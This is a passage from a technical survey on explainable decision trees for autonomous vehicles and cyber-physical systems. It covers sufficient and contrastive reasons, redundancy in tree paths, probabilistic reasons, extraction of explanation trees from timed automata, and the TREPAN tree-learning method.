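Without this restriction, a program could mislead by reporting conditions that are met in some situation between the two moments where the system still takes the old action. On the simulated road, the method explains that the vehicle switched from positive to negative acceleration because its position reached 1.48. Bewley and Lawry suggest explaining a longer period by finding every moment when the action changes and joining the explanations with "then".

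They implemented the search for only two features, though. They also trained a tree on a simulated lunar lander with eight features, for which ordinary counterfactuals are available but these temporal explanations are not. The search is easier with a few yes-or-no features, because a program can test every combination of changes. It may find more than one answer. If a path conflict and an ambulance appear at the same moment, either alone would have stopped the car, so somebody has to decide which to mention.

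### Starting from the action

In an action-first tree, the program starts from the observed action, keeps every branch whose condition holds in the recorded data, and follows those branches down for more detail. The data must come from the moment of the action. If a passenger asks about a stop ten seconds after it happens, the ambulance that caused it may already be gone.

Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, check their underwater vehicle's tree against the mission's current status and history. When the vehicle spirals up, the upper layer gives a short reason, such as a GPS fix. The leaf below adds that the vehicle is getting the fix at the start of a survey to improve the data.

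"Why not" questions need a separate root in this layout, because the tree has no leaves that name other actions. Schwammberger and Klös provide one in their crossing example by including the action "abort". If a passenger asks why the car isn't starting its turn, the system can answer from the branches under that root.

If several branches hold, the program can report all of them, each with a level of confidence. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues call confidence above 80% high, from 40% to 80% medium, and below 40% low. Their single-reason version gives the reason with the highest confidence and breaks ties using an order their expert recommended. This version can leave out the right reason. In one of their test scenarios, the most likely reason changed as more information arrived, so an operator given only one reason at first had not heard the one that later became most likely.

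A single event may also satisfy several branches. In the controller that Schwammberger and Klös analyse, an approaching car holds back if another car's priority is at least as high as its own. A car about to start its turn aborts only if the other car's priority is higher by a set margin, as an ambulance's would be. An ambulance meets both conditions, so a program that checks only the priorities would report a higher-priority car and an emergency vehicle, as if there were two vehicles. To avoid this, the program must also check which phase of the manoeuvre the car was in.

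If no branch holds, the program cannot give an explanation. The tree may lack the real reason, or the necessary data may be missing. Missing data is a particular risk underwater, where communication is limited and unreliable. Schwammberger and Klös suggest treating a missing explanation as a sign that the system has met a new situation and that its model needs an update. This sign is absent in a conditions-first tree, where even a situation the designers never imagined follows an ordinary-looking path.

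Sometimes a person is puzzled because nothing happened, which leaves no action to start from. Herbold and colleagues handle this by predicting which rule the person expected to fire and reporting that its conditions were not met. If somebody has deleted that rule, the program cannot find it, and the researchers leave that case to future work.

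## Is the traced path the shortest sufficient explanation?

A traced path guarantees the action, because every situation that meets its conditions ends at the same leaf. But the path may include unnecessary conditions, and it may leave out a condition that would have been enough on its own. The yes-or-no crossing tree has both problems.

If a car finds no path conflict and no emergency vehicle but does find another car with higher priority, the traced path through the tree has three conditions. The last one is enough to explain the stop, because the car stops for a higher-priority car whatever the other two answers are. If there is both a path conflict and an emergency vehicle, the traced path includes only the path conflict. Nothing can be removed from that explanation, but it omits the emergency vehicle, which alone would also have stopped the car.

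### What counts as a reason

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, give exact definitions for both kinds of question. Let T be the tree, v the situation to explain, and x any other situation. A set X of features is sufficient if holding those features at their current values guarantees the action:

for every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then T(x) = T(v)

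A sufficient reason, or abductive explanation, is a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped. It answers "why?".

A contrastive explanation answers "why not something else?". It is a set Y of features that could change the action while all the others keep their values:

there is an x such that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and T(x) ≠ T(v)

Again, no feature in the set can be dropped. For the crossing, the definitions give:

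| What the car finds | Path | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher priority only | no conflict, no emergency, priority | {priority} | {priority} |
| Conflict and emergency | conflict | {conflict}, {emergency} | {conflict, emergency} |
| None of the three | no conflict, no emergency, no priority | {conflict, emergency, priority} | {conflict}, {emergency}, {priority} |

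The last two columns determine each other. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set, and it is minimal if removing any member stops it from being a hitting set. Every sufficient reason is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, and every contrastive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the sufficient reasons. With a conflict and an emergency, for example, the only contrastive explanation is {conflict, emergency}. Either feature alone hits this set, so the two sufficient reasons are {conflict} and {emergency}.

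A sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, one could hold the reason fixed, change the features in the contrastive explanation it missed, and get a different action, which contradicts sufficiency. Conversely, if a set includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, the features outside it do not contain a complete one, so no change to them can alter the action.

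Under these definitions, an explanation gives the exact value of each numerical feature it includes. In the crossing with measured times, a car with a gap of 5.8 seconds and a clearing time of 4.5 seconds stops. Both features are necessary, but a passenger told that the gap was exactly 5.8 seconds learns little about other gaps. Izza and colleagues therefore also define path explanations, which keep the limits from the path. Here, those limits are a gap between 3 and 6 seconds and a clearing time of at least 3 seconds.

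Even in this explanation, the lower limit of 3 seconds is unnecessary, because the car would also have stopped for a shorter gap. Izza and colleagues drop whole features but leave dropping one side of an interval to future work. A program that treats every threshold test as a separate yes-or-no condition can drop the lower limit.

### How much of a path is redundant?

The crossing tree is a small case of a general result. Suppose a decision tree represents a function that is true if at least one of m features is true. Whichever feature the tree tests first, a "yes" settles the output and a "no" leaves the same problem with one feature fewer. The tree therefore has a path of m − 1 "no" answers followed by one "yes", and that "yes" is enough by itself to explain the output. Izza and colleagues prove that this happens with any learning algorithm that represents the function exactly, so even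 the smallest possible tree has such a path.

How often the long path occurs depends on how likely each feature is to be true. If every combination of features is equally likely, the average situation takes fewer than two tests, however large m is. But if each feature is rarely true, as with hazards on a road, the cases with a "yes" are spread almost evenly over the m leaves, and their average path has about (m + 1)/2 conditions when one would be enough.

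A traced path can include redundant conditions because paths in a tree must exclude each other, whereas good reasons often overlap. For example, a conflict and an emergency can occur together, so the tree has to put "no conflict" on the path to its emergency leaf to keep the two leaves separate. Izza and colleagues show that a tree has no redundancy only if every path is a sufficient reason, which they consider very unlikely in practice. A tree for XOR has no redundancy because both of its features always matter.

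In a check of 24 example trees from textbooks and research papers, every tree had at least one path with a redundant condition. In one textbook tree, a person reads a message if it is short, continues an earlier thread and comes from a known author. But the same person also reads every short message that starts a new thread, so they read short messages from known authors in either case. The follow-up condition is therefore redundant, and it counts against reading, because short messages that start a new thread are read whoever the author is.

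Their percentages are easy to misread, because they use three different bases. The crossing tree helps to separate them:

| Measure | At the crossing |
|---|---|
| Share of paths with at least one redundant feature | 2 of 4, or 50% |
| Share of all possible situations that follow those paths | 3 of 8, or 37.5% |
| Share of features that are redundant, on those paths only | 50% and 67%, average 58% |

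The last measure ignores paths without redundancy. If they counted as zero, the average at the crossing would be 29% instead of 58%.

The tools OSDT and GOSDT search for the best decision tree while penalising size, and their developers recommend the resulting trees as interpretable. In published trees from these tools, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant, and up to 60% of the features on a redundant path were unnecessary. The 60% comes from a path in a tic-tac-toe tree that checks five squares for an x, finds one at the bottom right and one at the top right, and outputs 1. Those two squares guarantee the output, so the other three checks are unnecessary. On average, 43% of the features on that tree's redundant paths were unnecessary. In a tree from BinOCT, another optimising tool, only 28% of paths were redundant, but two thirds of the features on them were unnecessary.

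Larger comparisons show how much depends on the data. Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets with Interpretable AI, a tool for learning readable trees, and limited them to six tests per path. On average, 32.1% of the paths were redundant. For individual datasets in their published selection, the share ranged from 0% for recognising handwritten digits to 86% for rating cars. Incremental Tree Induction, an older tool that tends to grow deeper trees, averaged 46.9%. (The published table for that tool repeats the first tool's figures, so it gives no separate breakdown by dataset.)

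Even when a tree has many redundant paths, they may cover few situations. In a tree about biodegradable chemicals, 30% of the paths were redundant, but they covered only 1% of the possible situations. In the car tree, the redundant paths covered 89%. These coverage figures give every combination of features equal weight, so they don't show how often a user would receive a redundant explanation.

In deep trees, a sufficient reason can be much shorter than the path. One path in a tree about thyroid disease had length 40, but its sufficient reasons had only five or six features. Part of that difference probably comes from repeated tests on the same feature, which a program could merge anyway. Izza and colleagues report such repeated tests in trees from this tool.

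### Removing the redundant conditions

To remove redundancy, a program can try to do without each feature in turn. Izza and colleagues describe this procedure:

1. Fix the features on the path and free all others, so that they may take any value.
2. Free one of the fixed features as an experiment.
3. Walk down the tree from the root. At a test on a free feature, follow every branch. At a test on a fixed feature, follow only the branches that agree with the path.
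4. If the walk reaches a leaf with a different action, fix the feature again. Otherwise, leave it free.
5. Repeat for the remaining features, and return those that are still fixed.

For the car that stops only because of priority, the program first frees the conflict feature. The "yes" branch leads to STOP, and so does the "no" branch, through "no emergency vehicle" and "higher priority", so the conflict feature is redundant. The emergency feature is redundant for the same reason. When the program frees priority too, it can reach GO, so it puts priority back and returns it as the reason.

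Checking one removal at a time is enough because sufficiency is monotone, meaning that adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. If removing a feature breaks the guarantee now, removing it later, when fewer features are fixed, would too, so the program never has to retry a feature.

Each walk visits a node at most once, so the running time grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree times the number of features. Izza and colleagues needed an average of 0.06 seconds to remove the redundancy from a whole tree made with Interpretable AI, which took 70 seconds to train. For trees made with Incremental Tree Induction, removal took longer than training, but only 0.29 seconds on average.

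*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) proves that testing features for removal in this way gives an irreducible reason in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A program can also use this method without a particular situation, by starting from the path to any STOP leaf and removing features until it has an irreducible condition that always leads to STOP.

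The procedure starts from the path, so it can't find the emergency vehicle when a conflict is also present. If the program instead started with all the features fixed and freed the conflict first, it would end with the emergency vehicle as the reason. Izza and colleagues deliberately exclude such answers because they want an explanation that holds for every situation on the path, and most cars with a path conflict have no emergency vehicle nearby. That suits an engineer checking a leaf, but a passenger who can hear the siren would probably want the emergency vehicle given as the reason.

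### Why an irreducible reason may not be the shortest

Removing conditions until none can go doesn't always give the shortest explanation. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, use a tree that recognises Cattleya orchids by four features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and sympodial growth, in which new shoots take over from old ones. For a plant with all four, the path contains all four. It has two sufficient reasons:

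- fragrant flowers and sympodial growth
- one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth

The order in which a program removes conditions determines which sufficient reason it finds. If it removes "fragrant flowers" first, it ends with three conditions, none of which it can drop, but if it removes "one or two leaves" first, it ends with only two. *ExplAIner* (2026) includes a more general construction, in which decisions have exactly two sufficient reasons and the designer can choose their lengths.

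A path can be longer than the shortest explanation even when none of its conditions can be dropped. *Sufficient Reasons*, from the documentation for PyXAI, a Python library that explains tree-based models, applies the same tree to a plant with none of the four features. The path has two conditions: the plant doesn't have fragrant flowers, and it doesn't have one or two leaves. Both are needed to guarantee the classification. But the absence of sympodial growth, which the path never tests, is enough by itself to guarantee the same result.

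A program can list every contrastive explanation quickly. The leaf search for "why not" questions already finds one set of features per leaf, those that would have to change to reach it, and the program only has to discard any set that contains another. To find the shortest sufficient reason, it then has to choose the fewest features that include at least one from every remaining set. This is the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

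Decision trees can produce hard cases, as a simple construction shows. For any collection of k sets of features, we can build a tree that tests k switches in a row. If a switch is on, the tree moves to the next one. If switch j is off, the tree tests the features in set j and outputs GO only if all of them are off. Every other leaf is STOP. In the current situation, every switch and feature is on, so the action is STOP. Changing the action to GO requires turning off one switch and all the features in its set, so each contrastive explanation consists of one of the original sets plus its switch.

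A switch hits only its own set, so replacing the switch with a feature from that set never makes a reason longer. The shortest sufficient reason is therefore the same size as the smallest hitting set of the original collection. A program that always found the shortest reason quickly would also solve the minimum hitting set problem quickly.

The difficulty is smaller in practice. Audemard and colleagues compared the simple removal procedure with an exact solver on up to 100 decisions from each of their trees. In 11 of the 12 datasets they report in detail, the median explanation length was the same with both methods. In the other, a dataset on reoffending, the median was 14 conditions with simple removal and 13 with the solver.

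But even the shortest reasons were often long. The median was 16 conditions for a dataset about adults' incomes and 20 for one about farm advertisements. Audemard and colleagues had set no limit on the trees' depth, and the income trees averaged nearly 13,000 nodes. When a tree is that large, removing redundancy doesn't make its decisions easy to explain.

### How many reasons can one decision have?

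One decision can also have many shortest sufficient reasons. If each set in the switch tree contains a single feature, every contrastive explanation pairs a switch with its feature. A shortest sufficient reason contains exactly one member of each pair, so k switches give 2ᵏ such reasons. With 20 switches, the tree has 41 leaves and over a million shortest reasons for one decision. Audemard and colleagues prove that the number of shortest reasons can grow exponentially.

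They also found enormous numbers of sufficient reasons in trees trained on real data. One image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664, some of which shared few pixels. Decisions about this kind of image had far fewer contrastive explanations, with a median of about 60. For COMPAS, a dataset about rearrest, decisions had a median of 16 sufficient reasons and a maximum of 444.

A reader who sees one reason from such a collection may learn little about the rest. Audemard and colleagues therefore propose reporting the necessary features, which occur in every sufficient reason, and the relevant features, which occur in at least one. A program can find both in polynomial time even when it can't list the reasons. By the duality, a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone could change the action. Sympodial growth is necessary for the orchid with all four features. At the crossing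 with both a conflict and an emergency, neither is necessary, but both are relevant.

The COMPAS example in PyXAI's documentation shows why the choice among reasons matters. For a person over 45 with no prior offences, the tree predicts no rearrest. This decision has 15 sufficient reasons, and the shortest has four threshold conditions. After merging, one of the 15 reduces to three readable conditions, on the type of offence, the number of prior offences and a risk score. Only the condition on the risk score appears in all 15 reasons.

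That short reason doesn't mention race or sex, but 4 of the 15 reasons include "not African American", and several include conditions on sex and other ethnic groups. An organisation that publishes one reason per decision could always choose one that doesn't mention race, if one exists, and each explanation would still be correct. Anyone checking for discrimination needs the list of relevant features, or a contrastive explanation that includes race.

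Another page of the PyXAI documentation, *Direct Reason*, traces the path for a person with the same characteristics. The path has ten threshold conditions, or nine after merging, including conditions on race and sex. These ten conditions are only roughly comparable with the four in the other example, because the two examples use separately trained trees of 564 and 574 nodes.

### Accepting reasons that usually hold

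A sufficient reason must hold in every possible situation, however rare, which is one cause of its length. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, describe a common remedy, which is to require the guarantee only with a probability of at least δ:

Pr(T(z) = T(v) | zᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X) ≥ δ

Here z is a random situation drawn from a stated distribution. When δ = 1 and every situation is possible under that distribution, this is the ordinary definition.

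Suppose that emergency vehicles appear in 1% of approaches, independently of the other features. For a car that goes, the full reason has three conditions: no conflict, no emergency vehicle and no higher-priority car. With δ = 0.95, the program can drop the emergency-vehicle condition, because the other two conditions lead to GO 99% of the time. The shorter explanation omits the condition whose failure matters most. Choosing δ by frequency alone ignores how serious a rare exception would be.

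Weakening the requirement makes reasons harder to find. Bassan and colleagues report an earlier proof that finding a probabilistic reason with no removable part is NP-hard, even for decision trees. The removal procedure relied on monotonicity, but probability is not monotone, since adding a condition to a reason can lower the chance of the action. At the crossing, for example, finding no conflict lowers the chance of stopping from 7/8 to 3/4.

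A program that removes one condition at a time can therefore stop before it reaches the shortest explanation. Suppose an alarm stays silent when two sensors agree, and each sensor independently reads "normal" 90% of the time and "high" otherwise. Today both read "high". Together the two readings guarantee silence, but either one alone makes it only 10% likely. With δ = 0.8, the program can't remove just one condition, but it could remove both, because the alarm is silent 82% of the time overall.

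The empty explanation that remains is valid under the definition but useless to anyone asking about the silence. The same can happen at the crossing, where the empty explanation, "the car usually stops", meets any threshold up to 87.5%. Probabilistic reasons are most useful for actions that are uncommon unless particular conditions hold.

Bassan and colleagues found that the problem becomes easier again for explanations of the tree's behaviour as a whole. They take the average, over all situations, of the probability that fixing the chosen features preserves the action. This average never falls when more features are fixed. At the crossing with eight equally likely states, the two measures compare as follows:

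| Fixed features | Chance of stopping for the car with only priority against it | Average over all states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.781 |
| Conflict | 0.750 | 0.813 |
| Conflict and emergency | 0.500 | 0.875 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Because the average is monotone, a program can again remove features one by one. Bassan and colleagues prove that it can find an irreducible set for a tree in polynomial time, and the result extends to neural networks if the distribution is a fixed dataset. An engineer could use such a set to decide which features to show on a dashboard. The set can't replace the explanation of one stop, because a feature that rarely matters may have been decisive in that case.

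### Does redundancy make trees uninterpretable?

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not be called interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. They argue that unnecessary conditions can do harm because a physician who reads them may overlook the symptoms that matter. Their measurements support the narrower claim that the path is often longer than necessary, even in trees optimised for size. The researchers did not measure whether people misunderstand the longer explanations.

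Their own algorithms also provide the best reply to the broader claim. If a program can remove the redundancy in a fraction of a second, a tree still gives users much better access to irreducible reasons than most models do. In *PyXAI*, a talk from April 2026, Audemard, Marquis and colleagues call trees "computationally intelligible" because many questions about them can be answered efficiently. Finding one irreducible reason takes polynomial time for a tree but is NP-hard for random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. It is also NP-hard for decision lists, which are if-then rules in a fixed order and look at least as readable as trees. Izza and colleagues accept much of this in their conclusion, where they attribute the interpretability of trees to how efficiently rigorous explanations can be computed.

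State and colleagues object to the standard itself, questioning the assumption that a path must be succinct to make a tree interpretable. They also point out that sufficient reasons are undefined for a partly specified situation. If a passenger asks what the car does when there is no path conflict, without mentioning the other two features, the car might stop or go, so there is no single action to give a sufficient reason for. A program could still list the paths that remain possible. State and colleagues add that sufficient reasons are generally intractable to compute, except for ordinary trees, which test one feature at a time.

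Sufficient reasons also depend on which combinations of features count as possible. If an emergency vehicle always has higher priority than other cars, "no other car with higher priority" rules out an emergency vehicle, so the reason for going needs only two conditions instead of three. One of the algorithms that Izza and colleagues propose accepts such rules. Without these rules, a program may keep a condition that drivers would consider obvious.

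The broader claim therefore seems too strong for trees that come with a program to remove redundant conditions, but fair for the common practice of reading an explanation directly from the drawn tree. Whether to report the full path or a shortened one depends on who is asking. A passenger who asks why the car stopped needs only "another car had higher priority", while an engineer who wants to know why the car took so long to decide needs the two tests that came before the priority test.

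## How is an explanation tree extracted from a system's design?

Building an explanation model for a real vehicle takes detailed knowledge of what the system does in which situation. Engineers may already have written this knowledge down in a formal model, which they used to specify the software and to prove that its design is safe. Schwammberger and Klös propose to extract the explanation model from this formal model and then adapt it to the people who will receive the explanations.

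### From a timed automaton to a tree

Extraction starts from a timed automaton, a diagram of the phases a system goes through, with clocks that measure time. The phases are called locations, and the arrows between them are called transitions. A transition has a guard, which is a condition that must hold before the system can take the transition, and a list of operations that the system carries out as it does so. A location may have an invariant, a condition that must stay true while the system remains there.

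Their crossing controller has four locations, one clock and six transitions:

| Location | Guard | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Far away | a crossing is ahead | broadcast own priority, reset clock |
| Crossing ahead | path conflict, or another car's priority is at least as high | abort, add 1 to abort counter |
| Crossing ahead | no path conflict, and waiting time over | prepare, reset clock |
| Manoeuvre pending | another car's priority is higher by a set margin | abort, add 1 to abort counter |
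| Manoeuvre pending | no path conflict, and waiting time over | start, reset clock, add 1 to start counter |
| On crossing | turning time over | finish |

The invariants act as deadlines. The clock cannot run past the waiting time in the two middle locations, or past the turning time on the crossing. A car that finds no path conflict therefore moves on exactly when the waiting time ends.

To extract a tree, a program reads each row of the table from right to left. The operations become the actions someone might ask about, and the guard and invariant become the reasons. Schwammberger and Klös include every operation that a person or another machine could observe, even a change to a counter, and leave out only clock resets. The program then steps back to the transitions that lead into the location and adds their guards as a second layer of reasons. If it keeps stepping back, it finds every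 chain of conditions that can lead to the action and joins these chains into a tree.

The search needs a stopping rule, because the controller runs in a circle: a car that aborts can approach the crossing again. In the first model, EM1, the chains go back at most one earlier transition. In plain words, it looks like this:

```
broadcast priority         because  a crossing is ahead

prepare                    because  no path conflict AND waiting time over
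                           since    a crossing is ahead

start, start counter + 1   because  no path conflict AND waiting time over
                           since    no path conflict AND first waiting time over

abort, abort counter + 1   because  path conflict
                           OR       another car's priority at least as high
                           OR       another car's priority higher by the margin

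finish                     because  turning time over
                           since    no path conflict AND waiting time over
```

Even this largest tree leaves out the automaton's invariants, although Schwammberger and Klös count them as reasons. It includes only guards, so it can show why the car was allowed to start, but not why it started at that moment instead of waiting longer.

The branch for "abort" has no "since" layer, so a program can't always determine from it which phase the car was in. Schwammberger and Klös leave the question of whether the tree should include such a history to future work.

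Reasons are also hard to find when they consist of something not happening. A car may enter the crossing only if it has the highest priority, yet neither guard on the way to "start" refers to priority. The controller enforces the rule by making the car abort if a priority at least as high as its own arrives during the first wait. "Waiting time over" therefore also means that no such priority arrived, but a passenger could hardly guess that from the words.

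### Cutting the tree down

The next two steps hide whole branches. This is a simple form of slicing, a software engineering technique that reduces a program to the parts relevant to a chosen question. EM2 keeps the actions that fit the purpose of the explanation, which here is to explain unexpected behaviour at an intersection. EM3 keeps only those that matter to a particular type of explainee, here a passenger.

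| Model | Actions it can explain | Questions lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| EM1 | all seven | none of those about actions |
| EM2 | broadcast, prepare, start, abort, finish | Why did a counter go up? |
| EM3 | start, abort | Why did the car announce its priority? Why did it begin to prepare? Why did the turn end when it did? |

Omitting the counters removes little information, because they change for the same reasons that the car starts or aborts. An engineer who wants to know why a car aborts so often can still use the "abort" branch.

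Hiding branches can remove more of the explanation when one action leads to another. Schwammberger and Klös also describe a factory robot that carries parcels, and an engineer who only wants to know why it moves and stops. They would hide the branches for turning left and right. If the robot stopped because it was about to turn, the engineer could still find that reason under "stop", but would have no branch explaining why it was turning.

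For the passenger, Schwammberger and Klös leave out the broadcast and the preparation because nobody in the car can see them. They also leave out the end of the turn, which is visible, because they assume it needs no explanation. These are plausible guesses about passengers, but the researchers did not test them.

After preparing, the car stands at the crossing for the whole waiting time, perhaps with a clear road ahead, and a passenger may well ask why it isn't going. Schwammberger and Klös intend "abort" to cover such questions, but this leaves a gap that seems likely to matter, because the car has not aborted and none of the three reasons under "abort" needs to hold. The answer is under "start", where one of the two conditions, "waiting time over", is still false. A program would have to look there for the false condition, which is a different search from the one they describe.

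None of these cuts changes the branches that remain. The passenger's tree explains two actions instead of seven, but its conditions for "abort" are the same as in the engineer's tree. Shrinking a learned tree usually means treating different situations alike, which can make it wrong about some of them. The smaller extracted tree can't explain the actions it omits, but this failure is safer because a program can detect the missing branch and look in a larger tree.

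### Adding plain words and traffic rules

A program could do all the steps before EM4, but EM4 needs an expert, or documents such as requirements and formalised traffic rules, because the automaton contains only variables and thresholds. In *Explaining Cyber-Physical System Behavior with Digital Twins*, Michael, Schwammberger and Wortmann give the example of a car that brakes because a variable h has exceeded 70, which an expert would translate as an overheating battery.

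The added words can be wrong even if the condition is exact. EM4 labels a car whose priority is higher by the margin as an emergency vehicle, to reflect the rule that emergency vehicles have right of way. But an ordinary car's priority also grows while it waits. Suppose the margin is 100 points and a car gains one point per second. A car that has waited 130 seconds and approaches again will have 110 more points than one that has waited 20 seconds. The lower-priority car aborts, as designed, but the explanation given to its passenger wrongly cites an emergency vehicle. To justify the label, the designers would have to ensure that the priorities of ordinary cars never differ by the margin or more.

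The drawing of EM4 also lacks the "since" layer under "start" that EM3 still has, so the passenger can no longer learn that the car had already checked its path and waited once. This loss is unrelated to wording, and Schwammberger and Klös do not explain it.

EM5 starts as a copy of EM4 and changes during use. A passenger might rate explanations, ask for more detail or hide explanations they no longer need. More detail has to come from one of the larger trees, so the system should keep them. A passenger who tires of hearing about aborted turns and hides the whole branch will not find out when the reason is an ambulance. After a software update, a program would have to repeat the extraction or change the affected branches. Schwammberger and Klös describe when the model needs updating but leave the techniques to future work.

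### If the design model is incomplete or wrong

Schwammberger and Klös assume that the automaton is complete and correct, but their simplified controller shows how hard completeness is to achieve. Suppose a path conflict first appears while the manoeuvre is pending and lasts until the waiting time ends. The car cannot start the manoeuvre because its path is blocked, and the invariant prevents it from staying in the automaton's current location. It can abort only if a car with a much higher priority announces itself. Without such a car, the simplified version allows no transition, though the full protocol may rule this situation out. A real car would still have to do something, and a tree extracted from the simplified automaton could give the right reason for that action only by luck.

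An incorrect model is more dangerous, because the explanation can look correct. Suppose an update replaces the fixed waiting time with a measurement of the gap in traffic, and nobody changes the automaton. If the car starts after the old waiting time has passed, both conditions under "start" hold. The passenger hears that the waiting time was over, although the car no longer uses it. Schwammberger and Klös see one benefit in such errors, since a wrong explanation can help engineers find a mistake in the model.

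Formal proofs do not remove this problem. Schwammberger, in *From Explanation Correctness to Explanation Goodness*, requires explanations to follow from provably correct models, as Leue and colleagues do. Earlier work had proved the original crossing protocol safe, but that proof covers only the protocol, so someone still has to show that the car's software follows it.

The method also requires a model in which a program can identify actions and reasons. A neural network's weights, for example, contain no guards to copy. Michael and colleagues limit their approach to models that proceed in separate steps, and describe extracting explanations from continuous equations or AI models as ongoing research.

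### What researchers have built since

Schwammberger and Klös worked through their example by hand and gave no implementation. In 2024, Schwammberger still described the process as only conceptual, with worked examples for the crossing controller and for digital twins, which are software that receives data from a machine and sends commands back to it.

For digital twins, Michael and colleagues propose extracting one tree each from the description of the system, the model of its work processes, and the rules the twin uses to choose its actions. A program would then remove duplicate subtrees and merge the rest. If two sources contain the rule that a car must stop when its battery overheats, the merged tree contains it once. Unlike hiding branches, removing duplicates makes the tree smaller without losing any questions.

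Merging also helps when the reasons are spread over several components. Schwammberger gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that skips a room. A cable in the doorway may have blocked it, or a defective sensor may have corrupted its map. The model of a single component would probably contain only one of these reasons.

Later work from the same institute has mostly refined the requirements. In the bachelor's thesis *Validation of the MAB-EX Framework through Requirements Analysis and a Case Study* (2025), Leue collected 77 requirements from the literature and 21 from a traffic-management case, and described the Monitor, Analyze, Build, Explain procedure as too coarsely defined to be practical to implement. In August 2026, Leue and colleagues condensed the requirements to nine, including the ability to model the system, its context and the explainee. None of these works presents a program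 that turns a timed automaton into a tree.

In *On the Origins of Self-Explainability in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Akbari and Drechsler review the extraction process alongside methods that learn from data. They consider explanations from design models strong while the system behaves as modeled, but brittle when it doesn't. They value the reuse of existing models, but note that the process needs experts and that frequent updates are difficult.

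Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey (2026), researchers in Hamburg, have published working code for a related task. Their method, described in *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems*, explains why one system ended up in a different state than another system expected. It uses two state machines, one for the first system and one for the second system's model of it, together with assumptions about conditions such as the weather.

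Suppose a wind park orders a turbine to run normally, but the turbine adjusts its blades because of strong wind. A solver, which checks whether conditions can all be true together, finds that the two machines cannot end in the same state. The algorithm then removes the turbine's conflicting assumptions one at a time, starting with the most heavily weighted, until the states can match. The removed assumptions are the explanation, which here is the wind speed.

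This method can work with incomplete state machines, because assumptions can stand in for missing details. But it explains one mismatch at a time, so there is no tree for an engineer to inspect in advance. The algorithm also never puts an assumption back, so an explanation may include an unnecessary one.

In *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, Dominik and Drechsler (2026) start from a specification already written in plain words. Before they program a function, some development teams write short scenarios that list the situation, the triggering event and the expected result. A scenario for the crossing might be "Given a pending manoeuvre, when an emergency vehicle announces its priority, then the car aborts." To explain an abort, a program can work back from the result to the situation and event, so no expert has to translate variables. Dominik and Drechsler apply the method to exceptions in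 a processor based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions.

Existing tools can also run each scenario as a test of the finished software. This gives some evidence that the specification is correct, at least for the values tested. Extracting the tree from a timed automaton does not provide this evidence by itself. Even with the tests, the specification can still be incomplete.

### Trees drawn by hand

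Blumreiter and colleagues drew the tree of causes for a driver who has to stop at roadworks without deriving it from a formal model. The explanation program only reads the system's variables, so it needs no access to the source code and little or no change to the system. Engineers can draw such a tree from the requirements before the software exists, or add one to a system that is already in use. They can also choose how much of the system's inner workings to disclose.

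The work still takes somebody who knows the system well and thinks of every reason in advance. Blumreiter and colleagues mention that the roadworks controller might also stop a car out of fairness to others that have waited a long time. If the person drawing the tree forgets this reason and no other applies, the driver gets no explanation. A backward search through a complete model would find the fairness rule, because it follows every transition that leads to a stop.

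People are better than extraction at recording the reason for an action when that reason is the absence of something. In the executable model that Blumreiter and colleagues use for follow-up questions, engineers write the controller's rules as scenarios and attach an explanation to each one. The explanation for the default rule is that a car may enter because nothing indicates otherwise. Extraction from the crossing controller gives only "waiting time over" for the same kind of reason. The scenarios can also serve as the final program, so the explanation model and the software cannot diverge, although an attached explanation could still be wrong.

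Schwammberger and Klös expect that adding plain words to an extracted tree takes less work than drawing a whole tree by hand, but they did not measure this. Their tree for the passenger has only two actions and five conditions. An engineer who knows the controller could write it down in minutes. Extraction is more likely to save work for large models and ones that change often, since a program can repeat it after every update.

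## How is an explanation tree learned from a system's behaviour?

If a neural network chooses a car's actions, engineers have no guards or rules to copy into an explanation model. But they can run the network on recorded or invented situations and use a learning program to fit a tree to the results.

### Questioning the system

*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) described a simulated fighter pilot that explained its decisions after a mission by replaying them. If someone asked why it had started using its weapons, the program recalled the situation and checked that the pilot would decide the same way again. It then removed facts about the situation one at a time. A fact mattered if the pilot decided differently without it. Explaining the weapons decision took seven replays of altered situations. Two showed that the enemy aircraft mattered, and five showed which facts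 about it did. The program stored the results as rules so it could explain similar decisions without new replays.

This method queries the agent itself, so it needs no surrogate. But it can miss reasons when each is enough on its own to cause the action. A car that stops for both a path conflict and an ambulance would still stop if either one were removed, so the method would count neither as a reason.

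Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built a whole tree by querying a trained network. Ordinary tree learners run short of data near the leaves because every test divides the examples into smaller groups. Their program, TREPAN, makes up for this by generating new examples that satisfy all the tests on the path so far and having the network classify them. It uses at least 1,000 examples to choose each test.

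TREPAN also decides which part of the tree to extend next. For each node, it calculates

priority = share of examples that reach the node × (1 − fidelity at the node)

Suppose 40% of examples reach one node, where the tree and the network agree 95% of the time, and 5% reach another, where they agree 70% of the time. The priorities are 0.020 and 0.015, so TREPAN extends the first node, although the tree is much less reliable at the second. A node for emergency vehicles that covers 1% of examples can never have a priority above 0.01.

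Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four datasets, covering heart disease, voting in Congress and two kinds of DNA sequence. With at most 15 tests per tree, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. They were also more accurate than trees that a standard learner fitted directly to the data. For heart disease, the network was right in 84.5% of cases, the TREPAN tree in 81.8% and the ordinary tree in 71.0%.

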